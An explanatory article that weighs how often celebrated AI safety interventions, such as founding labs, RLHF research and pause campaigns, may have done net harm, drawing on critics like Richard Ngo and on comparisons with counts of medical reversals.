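# How Often AI Safety Interventions Turned Out to Do Harm

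## What it means for an AI safety action to reverse sign

AI safety is the effort to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, from ordinary misuse to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers try to make AI models behave as their developers intend, and to test whether they do. Funders such as Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) support this work, and AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Campaign groups such as PauseAI press for limits on development, and officials work on safety at bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 400 in total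 in 2022. These headcounts are rough guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one reader argued that they might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated from the companies' staffing that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

AI safety attracts a lot of argument for a field its size. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described the debate intensifying in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The factions it describes range from people who want AI built as fast as possible to people who fear it could end humanity. Critics with quite different views claim that AI safety work has itself done damage, but there is no accepted figure for how often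 this has happened.

### The terms

An *intervention* here means an action with an identifiable date that someone takes mainly to reduce risks from AI. It can be a grant, the founding of an organisation, a research programme, an open letter, a bill or a company policy. It counts as *celebrated* if documents from the time show people other than those who did it praising it as good for safety. This excludes a company's press release about its own policy and praise that someone remembers ten years later.

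The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its net effect was good and negative if its net effect was bad. Whether an effect is good or bad depends on the *yardstick*, which is the outcome used to measure it, such as the speed of AI progress or the chance of catastrophe. A *verdict* is a published judgement of an intervention's sign, made after the event and supported by reasons. A *sign reversal* occurs when people expect an intervention's sign to be positive but later judge that it was negative.

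A verdict is someone's opinion of an action's sign, and it can be wrong because no one observes the sign directly. Anyone who counts reversals is therefore counting verdicts, and has to decide how far to trust them.

Not every disappointment is a reversal. An intervention can end in any of four ways:

- **It worked.** Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. They make such tricks much harder, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. That is an insider's view of a narrow task, but on that task it is a success.
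- **It did nothing.** In March 2023 many prominent people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. It "got nowhere", as a columnist put it in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024).
- **It lapsed.** Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of research on existential risk, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Whatever good it was doing as an institution stopped. A company can let a safety policy lapse in the same way.
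- **It did harm.** The founding of OpenAI, which concern about safety helped to bring about, is the case that critics cite most readily. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts, and five of them thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Another thought OpenAI might be positive overall, because ChatGPT had woken up the policy world.

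Only the fourth outcome is a reversal. Critics angry about a broken promise or a wasted petition often describe it as harm, but including such cases will make the count of reversals far too high.

### The fraction

The quantity to estimate is a share:

> reversal share = celebrated interventions with a negative net effect ÷ all celebrated interventions

The reversal share includes interventions that did nothing in its denominator, which can change the result a great deal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, guessed that work such as improving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or security now has roughly 60/40 odds of helping rather than hurting, but that by far the most likely result is no difference at all. As an invented example, if 90 of 100 interventions did nothing, six helped and four did harm, the reversal share would be 4 percent, although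 40 percent of the interventions that had an effect did harm. Both figures are correct, so a writer can alarm or reassure readers by choosing which one to report.

The denominator also depends on how much praise an intervention needs to count as celebrated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six interventions did harm and all six were among the 20 most famous in the field. They would make up 30 percent of those 20, but 3 percent of the 200 that somebody once praised in print.

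The word "net" is harder to define, because people who agree that the safety movement did damage may mean opposite things. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argued that the movement inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. That harm is acceleration, which is bad by the movement's own standards. *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, a newsletter essay written two months earlier, complained that the same people may have done "irreparable damage to AI research" by using up its time, attention and money. That complaint is about delay, which, if it happened, would be a success by the standard of slowing progress. The two critics disagree about both what happened and whether it was bad, so nobody can add their verdicts together as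 two findings of harm.

Using the chance of catastrophe as the yardstick avoids that muddle, but changes in that chance are hard to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and models it as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 0.01 a month sums to 0.12 over twelve months, which gives a roughly 11 percent chance of catastrophe in that time (1 − e^(−0.12)). An intervention is helpful if it lowers the hazard and harmful if it raises it. But according to the paper, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The yardstick therefore defines harm clearly, but anyone applying it has to argue from proxies such as the date of a model's release or the amount of money that flowed into a company.

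A net effect is also a difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the intervention. Karnofsky gave an example in which the choice of counterfactual changes the verdict. A piece of alignment research excites people, who pursue it instead of another approach that would have worked, and it fails. The project merely failed if the counterfactual is that the researchers did nothing and everything else stayed the same, but it did tremendous harm if the counterfactual is that they and their admirers took the better approach. Most published verdicts don't specify which counterfactual they use.

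Whether an action seems to have done harm also depends on when it is judged, so a verdict without a date is hard to use. The Irish Times column declared that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. That November, the newsletter essay predicted a "preference cascade" against AI safety, meaning a sudden shift in which people drop a view and pretend they never held it. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, used the same phrase for a rush in the opposite direction. He described members of Congress crowding into a meeting with Nate Soares, a safety advocate who had previously struggled to get their attention. Anyone who scored two decades of public warnings in late 2024 would have recorded a waste of effort or worse, but might score them differently now. The later reading could also be wrong, since thezvi is a partisan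 of the cause and attention from lawmakers does not in itself make AI safe.

The time horizon also matters. Wiblin's 60/40 odds were for a judgment made in hindsight, 20 to 50 years from now. Over billions of years, he thought 51/49 was more realistic, and Karnofsky thought the odds were even closer to 50/50.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI safety has backfired" can mean that many interventions did harm, that the movement did more harm than good overall, or that particular people made foolish decisions. Evidence for any one of these is only weak evidence for the others.

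McLean's interviews contain all of them. Adam Gleave said that the community's track record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world", which is a claim about the total. The five who regretted the three companies were judging particular actions. Ryan Greenblatt said that most things people in the field do are probably mistakes, but he explained that the work seemed to him perhaps three times worse than it would be if people understood the situation better. Such work could still do some good. None of the interviewees estimated the share of interventions that reversed, and the interviews could not have produced one, because McLean did not draw a representative sample, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a historically influential group that several interviewees criticised) was available, and when five people raised a view, the other twelve did not necessarily reject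 it.

A decision can also be foolish without doing harm. The Irish Times columnist called the pause petition a bad idea and said it achieved nothing. If he was right on both counts, the signatories made a bad decision that changed nothing. A careful decision based on good evidence can still turn out terribly.

The share and the total can differ because only the total takes the size of each effect into account. If *e* is an intervention's effect on the chosen yardstick, the share is the fraction of interventions with *e* below zero, and the total is the sum of all the *e*'s.

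In an invented example, nine of ten celebrated interventions each do 1 unit of good and the tenth does 20 units of harm. The reversal share is only 10 percent, but the total effect is 9 − 20 = −11. One harm outweighs nine equal benefits whenever it is more than nine times the size of each. If instead nine interventions each do 1 unit of harm and one does 20 units of good, the reversal share is 90 percent and the total effect is +11.

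AI safety actions may well differ in the size of their effects. Founding a company that goes on to build frontier models may matter more than a hundred workshops, whether it helps or harms. Showing that most of the movement's actions were harmless therefore doesn't show that it did good overall, and a single enormous harm is very little evidence of how often such actions go wrong. The movement's total effect also includes work that no one ever celebrated, which the share of actions that reversed sign excludes by definition.

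In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) put the probability that the movement has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", a number he held very loosely. The remaining 40% is his doubt about the sign of the movement's total effect, not the share of interventions that did harm.

### Why the share matters

The share can't settle whether the movement did good, but it is a check on the many people who now call an action robustly good. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposed measures for the United States in August 2026. Each was supposed to pass five tests, including that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and that it should not set up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations chose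 twenty options for Europe from a longlist of more than forty. Its evaluators rated how each would perform in five imagined futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway takeoff, and voted for their favourites.

These are sensible ways to choose, and Fist and colleagues admit they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides. But both methods rely on the raters' foresight, and neither tests that foresight against how earlier favourites turned out. One of the options CFG marks as most urgent is investment in foundational safety science. Karnofsky used alignment research, which is much the same thing, as his example of work that "seems really nice" but could still do great damage by giving people false confidence or helping a group of humans seize power. He thinks people will always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. Anthony DiGiovanni,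 who compiled *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire in AI safety, goes further. He doubts that anyone can weigh the dangers against the benefits precisely enough to determine an intervention's sign without an arbitrary judgement.

The share of celebrated past actions that turned out to do harm would be evidence in that dispute. Suppose it were 10 percent (an invented figure). Someone who puts the chance of harm from a new proposal at 1 percent is then claiming that it is ten times safer than those actions, whose backers also expected them to help. That may be true, since the new proposal may be smaller, easier to undo, or of a kind that has rarely gone wrong, but its backers would need to give a reason. A share near zero would count against DiGiovanni's doubts, but only to the extent that the verdicts behind it were reliable.

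Estimating how often celebrated safety interventions did harm takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to choose the standard for judging harm, because a judge who chooses it after seeing the cases can also choose the result. The second is to list the celebrated interventions using documents of the time, before anyone looks up the verdicts, so that notorious cases don't displace forgotten ones. Each intervention on the list then needs a counterfactual. The next step is to correct for hindsight, for actions that nobody has judged, and for the interests of the people who judged the rest, and then to check whether earlier verdicts of harm have lasted. The final step is to count the cases, state the counting rules, and give a range for the result.

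## Who says the AI safety movement has done net harm, and why

Most of the people who have published the view that the movement did harm are current or former members of the field. Richard Ngo has made the longest case, in *What just happened?* (2026), part of a series of essays on the history of alignment research. He worked on DeepMind's safety team and moved to OpenAI in 2021. He includes himself among the people who went wrong, and says he joined OpenAI largely for the prestige.

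### How safety research came to speed up AI

Ngo says the plan was to make progress on alignment faster than on *capabilities*, meaning what AI systems can do. He argues that alignment researchers instead did a great deal to advance capabilities at all three of the companies leading the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on abstract theory and discouraged people from looking for direct applications. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, argued that AGI might come from ordinary neural networks, so researchers could start learning to align them right away. Ngo thinks this forecast has held up well. He objects to what happened after Christiano joined OpenAI: colleagues there wanted the same projects for different reasons, Christiano did not criticise the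 company in public, and people took the success of his forecasts as a sign that OpenAI's strategy was sound.

Christiano and others had schemes for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems too capable for a person to check directly. But they mostly built reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Ngo thinks someone who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed to scale up OpenAI's GPT language models, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed stronger models to study. Other safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, because a model that looks things up might be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo ranks among the events that did most to speed up AI.

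DeepMind had put its hopes in games and virtual worlds and paid little attention to the first GPT models. Then Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as alignment work, and according to Ngo it mattered for the later development of Gemini. Anthropic's first paper proposed a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that the company was building the assistant to have something to align, and that this assistant was the predecessor of Claude.

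Each group could tell itself that someone else would do this anyway, though that would most likely have been another team that also gave alignment as its motive.

Ngo is hardest on the *overhang* argument. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in AI progress. Defenders of the argument say that using it up early will make progress slower later, when AI is more dangerous. Ngo noticed that people applied this to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other limit would hold things back in the end. One commenter objected that he had misread the argument. Its defenders had always accepted that AGI would come sooner, but hoped for more months at the dangerous level because AI would reach it while there were fewer chips to run on. The correction is fair, but the argument may still fail. Another commenter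 thinks it somewhat more likely than not that AI will start improving its own software before the spare chips run out. If so, the people who hurried to use up the overhang did it at about the worst possible time.

Much of this account rests on memory and guesses about motives, and Ngo has had to correct it. He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as they grow. He withdrew the accusation after a reader pointed out that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months.

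Other people have provided some support for his case, though. Irving, explaining his later move to the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that technical safety work in AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the first effect would outweigh the second, and he thought the arguments for this were often correct but found them uncomfortable to live with. A co-author of *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, commented under Ngo's essay that scores on about half the benchmarks the team tested correlated highly with general capabilities. A model may score better on one of those only because it is more capable. This shows how easily people confuse safety work with capabilities work, but it doesn't show that safety research sped up AI progress.

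Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has also attacked Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* associates Habryka and Ngo with a wider worry that the field has lost integrity as it has become larger, more professional and more mainstream.

Ngo does not claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and says he can't do that kind of large-scale reasoning reliably. He is confident about a pattern he calls *pessimization*, in which people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, and he thinks nobody should trust such people with great power. In his essay, he judges many individual actions against the field's own plan but leaves open the movement's total effect on the chance of catastrophe. Citing him as saying that AI safety has done net harm overstates his claim.

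### The replies to Ngo

One reader of the series replied that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and that telling people how much AGI mattered was bound to make some of them race towards it. On this view, a poor ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress need not show that anybody made a mistake, because it isn't clear that any feasible plan would have had a much better one. This is a good defence against the charge of foolishness but not against the charge of harm, since an action that speeds up AI does so whether or not the effect was avoidable.

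Other readers asked what Ngo was comparing the field with. One commenter on *What just happened?* thinks that if everybody concerned about AI safety had vanished, alignment would be in a worse state at today's level of capabilities, which would mean that the field has done what it set out to do. Another agreed that vanishing wouldn't have helped, but thought the field had plausibly done worse than it would have by following an obvious alternative, such as refusing to do capabilities work or to join the companies. The first commenter offered an analogy from effective altruism, the charitable movement that much of AI safety developed alongside. Its members could have done more for animals if none of them had moved on to other causes, but that doesn't mean they harmed animals.

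Whether an action did net good or net harm depends on what would have happened without it. By that test, the movement as a whole may have done net good even if some of its actions didn't. The same commenter was much less sure about the founding of Anthropic, which may have moved people out of safety work and into building models.

Sam Marks gave the most careful answer to Ngo. He leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the question. He accepts that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he doubts that they did. Many of the faults that make an AI model a poor product are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably make models easier to sell and attract investment. Pointing this out does little to settle whether alignment work did net harm until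 somebody has also counted the benefits.

Marks thinks there are benefits too. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they write out something like their reasoning in language people can read. They are also of some use for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaves. He thinks building AI from language models probably had a lot to do with this, although he agrees that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

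Ngo replied that nobody can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably, and that most of the good news was luck. If he is right about the first point, nobody can show whether the work helped or hurt. He proposes judging the reasoning instead of the result. He wants the community to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to check as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising an employer's research strategy. One reader answered that a norm this strict would require too much conformity and rule out too many plausible plans.

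Another argument against Marks's list of benefits doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It holds that companies would eventually have fixed these problems without help from people worried about catastrophe, because the problems embarrassed them or cost them money. On this view, helping made AI arrive sooner and left less time for harder problems that no customer complains about. The best reply in the discussion of *What just happened?* is that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to stop AI development until someone solves it. Early work on such a problem may have provided some safety that would otherwise have come too late.

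The alternatives might not have gone better. Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and Nvidia were also working on AI, and one commenter guessed that the safety community had brought progress forward by two to four years at the very most. The older school was not an obvious alternative either. By Ngo's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at one stage wanted to build AGI itself, and some readers of the series doubted that its kind of theory had produced much. Ngo favours research that aims at deep scientific understanding, and says people who can't think of an alternative should "go sit on a beach somewhere" rather than carry on as they are. Doing nothing is the right comparison, because an action does harm if the world would have been better without it, whether or not anyone had a better plan.

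Anthropic's defenders say that some acceleration was worth it to have a leading company that takes the danger seriously. They argue that Anthropic has done good alignment work and is likely to support a pause. Ngo answers that Amodei, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, did much to create the problem he now says Anthropic exists to solve.

He does give Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. But one commenter wondered whether releasing Claude first would have been better, since the public and politicians might now listen more to Anthropic and less to OpenAI. Another reader said outright that Anthropic should have gone first. These people all want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether holding Claude back helped or did harm.

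### Safety teams as cover for a race

A company's safety team could also do harm even if all its research is useful. Marks made this case when restating Ngo's view to him. He argued that good research done in the name of AI safety makes the label more credible. Companies can then use the label to recruit people for jobs that speed up the race, and those people can tell themselves that they are supporting safety. Ngo said that this captured part of what he meant, though he cares more about whether people's reasoning is easy to corrupt. Marks's recruiting example is hypothetical, and real examples are harder to find.

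A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote in a comment on the essay that, when they arrived in 2018, the company guided researchers on how to answer questions about existential risk. The guidance was to dismiss such talk as science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was building it, and then steer the conversation towards health or climate. The commenter said that changing this took months of internal lobbying, and that the resistance came from the middle of the organisation rather than the top. If the account is accurate, DeepMind used its experts as a reason not to discuss the danger. This is one person's recollection, and they also say that things steadily improved, partly because researchers such as Irving joined.

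People who defend working inside AI companies usually argue that somebody is going to build AI, so it should be people who are afraid of it. One commenter argued that if everyone with that fear quits, only people without it will remain. The same commenter thought that company heads who talk openly about the risk have helped campaigners for a pause a good deal, because senators would otherwise treat the campaigners as complete outsiders.

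Marks puts less weight on influence from within, because he thinks safety-minded staff have little political leverage over their employers and will have less as AI takes over more of the research. He also thinks it very unlikely that the best way to improve the world is to help one's preferred AI company go faster. He defends his own job on the grounds that the research is useful, so his defence depends on the benefits he listed.

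Ngo also objects to the word "safety" on political grounds. He says that when Anthropic set out to train "harmless" models, it mostly meant politically correct ones, and that AI companies then copied the methods of social media censors. An early Anthropic paper lists six categories of harm, and he considers only one, leaking personal information, clearly non-partisan.

Adam Gleave, one of the experts McLean interviewed, sees the same sort of work differently. He said that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a great benchmark for researchers trying to align it. Both descriptions could be true. A critic of censorship and a critic of acceleration may even condemn the same project for different harms.

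### Campaigns that may have backfired

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom McLean also interviewed, thinks pausing AI development would do harm. In her view, a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weak models to test their ideas on, make a jump in progress more likely when it ended, and push capabilities research underground, to places with looser rules.

These are objections to a pause, and the 2023 petition didn't produce one, so it can't have caused any of these harms. The same is true of an argument from Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk since 2009. Ngo quotes him as saying that a pause will do much more good later, and that an early one, especially if it is voluntary, may use up the opportunity. Belrose and Shulman may well be right about what a pause would do, but to show that the campaign for one has done harm, a critic needs to identify a harm that asking for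 a pause can cause even if no pause follows.

Polarisation is one possible harm, and *A brief list* includes the danger that activists turn people against their cause. Four of McLean's interviewees thought some people in the field pushed views that were too extreme or too weird. Another, Ben Cottier, warned that nothing gets done once an issue has become polarised. David Krueger instead thought the field was too scared of sensational language, because such language gets attention and makes the concern clear. These are impressions of tone, and without polling from before and after a campaign, they can't show whether it won or lost support.

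Ngo is more hopeful about the campaigners than about the rest of the field because they have been willing to confront the companies, but he worries about what politicians would do with their demand. He can easily imagine a law with "pause" in its title that in practice lets only one political party, only the president's favourite laboratory, or only the military have AI. Schmied's list includes a related point about AI governance in general, that centralising power raises the risk of authoritarian rule while spreading it raises the risk of misuse. A law that passes could therefore do harm in either direction, which makes it a riskier intervention than a petition that has no effect.

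### The view from outside

Two authors from outside the field give much the same account as Ngo. In *The Infinity Machine*, as Ngo quotes it, Sebastian Mallaby traces the start of "a destabilizing AI race" to the rapid scaling that he says Amodei, Irving and Christiano wanted. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support the scaling in question, that of GPT-2. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao says OpenAI reasoned that AGI was inevitable, so it had to keep building more powerful models to prepare the world for them. She thinks it was not inevitable, and that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backing, its ideology and Sam Altman's gift for raising money, could have set off the race.

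Ngo thinks Hao is wrong about this, because computing power was improving steadily and somebody else would eventually have built large language models. The harm is much larger if Hao is right, because then the race would not have happened without OpenAI, and anyone who helped found the company shares responsibility for all of it. If Ngo is right, OpenAI only made the race start sooner. The two books are not fully independent evidence for Ngo's account, because Hao quotes Amodei and Mallaby quotes Irving, who are both central figures in it.

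People who think the danger is overblown can accept all these facts and draw the opposite conclusion. To them, a chatbot that millions of people find useful is a benefit, and the safety researchers who helped build it did some good by accident. One commenter on *What just happened?* wrote that many outsiders had long thought alignment research spurred capabilities, with RLHF as a key example, and added that the rise of AI seemed to be a good thing. Such critics complain instead of waste and delay, like the damage to AI research alleged in the 2024 newsletter essay.

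### How common these views are

McLean's 17 interviews are the closest thing to a survey of opinion inside the field, but they fall well short of one. He asked each person, among other standard questions, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes or was making them now. The conversations were loosely structured, he sorted the answers into themes himself, and he warned readers not to treat the result as a scientific survey. The question also invited complaints, so the answers show what critics inside the field object to, but not how many people think the community has done more good than harm.

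The most common complaints had little to do with harm:

| Complaint | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract argument, too little evidence | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the big AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause is bad | 3 |
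| Neglected the public and government for too long | 3 |

People could raise more than one complaint and may have agreed with others they didn't mention, so each number is a minimum. Most of the complaints describe wasted effort or missed chances, and people disputed even those. Evan Hubinger, for example, defended the early theoretical work by arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time.

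The regret about the three companies is the clearest claim of harm. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. He wasn't sure how much the safety community had contributed to a race, and said only that it felt "a little bit true". Three interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause, and one supported it. Gleave made a harsher remark about the field's whole track record but hedged it with "quite possibly". McLean came away pretty optimistic about where the movement was heading.

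### Two guarded estimates

Schmied is one of a few people who have quantified their doubts about the movement. In June 2026 he gave it a 60 percent chance of having been net positive. He listed possible dangers of its work because he sensed overconfidence in the field and thought it could make people too eager to act. Some of these dangers would never appear in a history of AI progress. Work that prevents a takeover by AI may make a takeover by humans more likely, which could be worse. If future AIs have moral standing, methods for controlling them could seriously harm them.

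He left out several others that he found implausible, including the fear that failed predictions of doom will make the field lose credibility. He told one reader that people had known about every item on the list for years but probably hadn't thought of everything. Another reader suggested adding the risk that AI safety systems could give attackers a new way in. Security software often needs privileged access to the systems it protects, and it has a long history of creating this problem.

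Holden Karnofsky's estimate is about how hard it is to foresee the effects of any one person's work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he told Wiblin why he thought the long-run odds of helping rather than hurting were worse than 51/49. He said that the more people learn about all the far-fetched considerations they should have had in mind, the closer the figure will come to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small number. He applied this to himself, saying he has to live with the possibility that his own ultimate impact will be negative. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in.

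The expected share of interventions that do harm is the average of their individual chances of doing harm. If Karnofsky is right that each intervention that makes any difference has almost even odds of doing good or harm, then almost half of them should do harm, even if people sincerely praised them at the start. With Wiblin's 60/40 odds, the expected share is 40 percent. A count made today can't test either figure, because most of the effects they had in mind haven't happened yet.

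## How medicine and crime prevention count their own reversals

Doctors have often adopted treatments in good faith that later turned out not to help, and medical researchers have tried to count how often this happens. They have a big advantage over anyone judging AI safety work, because they can use randomised trials. In these trials, researchers decide by chance which patients get a treatment and which get a placebo, an older treatment or nothing extra. If there are enough patients, the groups will be much alike in everything except the treatment, so the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

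### From 2,044 articles to 146 reversals

The best-known count, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. It kept the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice, such as a drug, a procedure or a screening test. Of these, 981 examined a new practice and 363 tested an established one.

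They then sorted the 1,344 articles by result:

- **Replacement** (756): a new practice beat the standard of care.
- **Back to the drawing board** (165): a new practice did no better than the current one.
- **Reaffirmation** (138): an established practice beat a lesser one.
- **Reversal** (146): an established practice did no better than a lesser one.
- **Inconclusive** (139): the article gave no clear answer.

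The 139 inconclusive articles include studies of new practices as well as established ones. Subtracting the reversals and reaffirmations from the 363 tests of established practice leaves 79 inconclusive ones. Of the 363 tests, 40 percent reversed the practice, 38 percent reaffirmed it, and 22 percent were inconclusive.

The reversal share depends heavily on the 79 inconclusive tests. If Prasad and colleagues had dropped them, the share would have been 51 percent. If better studies had later shown all 79 practices to be no better than the alternative, it would have been 62 percent.

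An earlier and much smaller count had a similar result. Ipaktchian (2012) interviewed the researcher John Ioannidis about 35 trials from 2009 that tested established practices. A little less than half of the practices had failed to deliver the stated benefit. Ioannidis thought that doctors had adopted many of them long ago with little or no evidence.

### The same reversals over different denominators

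The 40 percent in *A decade of reversal* is a share of tests in one journal. Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, reported it as "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective", but doctors use many practices that nobody has tested in that journal. The tested practices may be worse than the rest, because researchers are more likely to run a trial when they doubt a practice than when its benefit is obvious, as with setting a broken leg. The journal's editors may also have preferred surprising results.

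*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, extended the count to JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. The team found 7,036 original articles, of which 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice. They excluded 1,373 trials of new practices, which left 1,644 of established ones. Of these, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results. The other 415 were tentative reversals, and the team kept 396 of them after checking for later evidence.

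In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (2021), Haslam, Gill and colleagues did the same for three cancer journals and found 64 reversals. The table gives each count as a share of each of three possible denominators.

| Study | Reversals | Share of tests of established practice | Share of all tests of a practice | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 40% of 363 | 11% of 1,344 | 7% of 2,044 |
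| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 24% of 1,644 | 13% of 3,017 | 6% of 7,036 |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 13% of 495 | 4% of 1,542 | 1% of 5,592 |

The choice of denominator can even change which study has the higher reversal rate. Reversals made up a slightly larger share of all tests in the three general journals than in the 2013 count (13 percent against 11), but a much smaller share of tests of established practice (24 percent against 40). The studies also covered different journals and years, and the 2013 count included every original article about a practice, while the later two included only randomised trials. Medicine has no single reversal rate, even among studies that share several authors and most of their method.

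Tests of established practice are the best of the three denominators for measuring how often accepted practices fail. A trial of a new treatment can't find a reversal, because doctors haven't adopted the treatment yet. Haslam and colleagues nevertheless used the 4 percent figure to suggest that evidence supports most cancer practices now in use. More than two-thirds of the trials in that denominator tested new practices, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones in use.

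Funding also affects which practices get tested. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its established product is useless. Industry helped fund 41 percent of the cancer trials that found reversals, according to Haslam and colleagues, but 78 percent of randomised cancer trials over a similar period.

### No better is not the same as harmful

A medical reversal is a weaker finding than harm. A drug that does nothing for patients counts as a reversal if doctors were already using it, whereas an AI safety action that changes nothing counts only as a failure. Vinay Prasad told American Medical News (2013) that the 146 practices "never worked", but that goes beyond the definition, because a treatment that works can still count as a reversal if it is no better than a simpler one.

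The practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail range from useless to dangerous. In a trial with pregnant smokers, 9.4 percent of the women given nicotine patches quit, compared with 7.6 percent of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compression stockings after a stroke did not prevent blood clots, and 5 percent of the patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. When paramedics used an automated device for chest compressions after cardiac arrest, 3.1 percent of patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5 percent of those who received compressions by hand.

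In at least seven of the 20 worked examples, people who received the established practice did worse than the comparison group on some outcome. That count can't be used to estimate how often this happened in the other reversals, because the researchers picked the 20 for variety.

The published totals don't give a rate of harm either. In their reply to peer reviewers, Herrera-Perez and colleagues said that some practices had done statistically significant harm, but that they had coded those trials simply as negative. A reviewer had pointed out that trials measure harm poorly, especially harm that appears later or outside the trial. Anyone who wants to know how often established practices hurt patients would have to review the 396 cases one by one.

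Harris and Buchbinder's *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath* separates ineffective care from harmful care, citing an estimate that around 30 percent of medical care is ineffective and another 10 percent is harmful. This is a rough estimate for care delivered, not practices tested, so it can't be combined with the counts of reversals. But if it is about right, counting ineffective care as harmful would make harm look four times as common as it is.

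### How many medical verdicts survived

A single trial can be wrong, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of each practice on their tentative list. A systematic review gathers all the trials of a question that meet set standards. The results for the 415 tentative reversals were:

| Result of the search | Reversals |
|---|---|
| A review confirmed the reversal | 209 |
| A review was inconclusive | 109 |
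| No review existed | 78 |
| A review refuted the reversal | 19 |

The team removed the 19 refuted reversals. They made up less than 5 percent of the tentative list, but that figure understates how often reviews refuted a verdict, because nearly half the list never got a clear second answer. Among the 228 practices where a review reached a conclusion, 8 percent of the verdicts were refuted. The rate was higher for cancer, though the numbers were much smaller. Of 68 tentative reversals, reviews confirmed 20 and refuted four, or one in six of those with a clear result. Three reviews were inconclusive, and Haslam and colleagues found no review for the other 41 practices.

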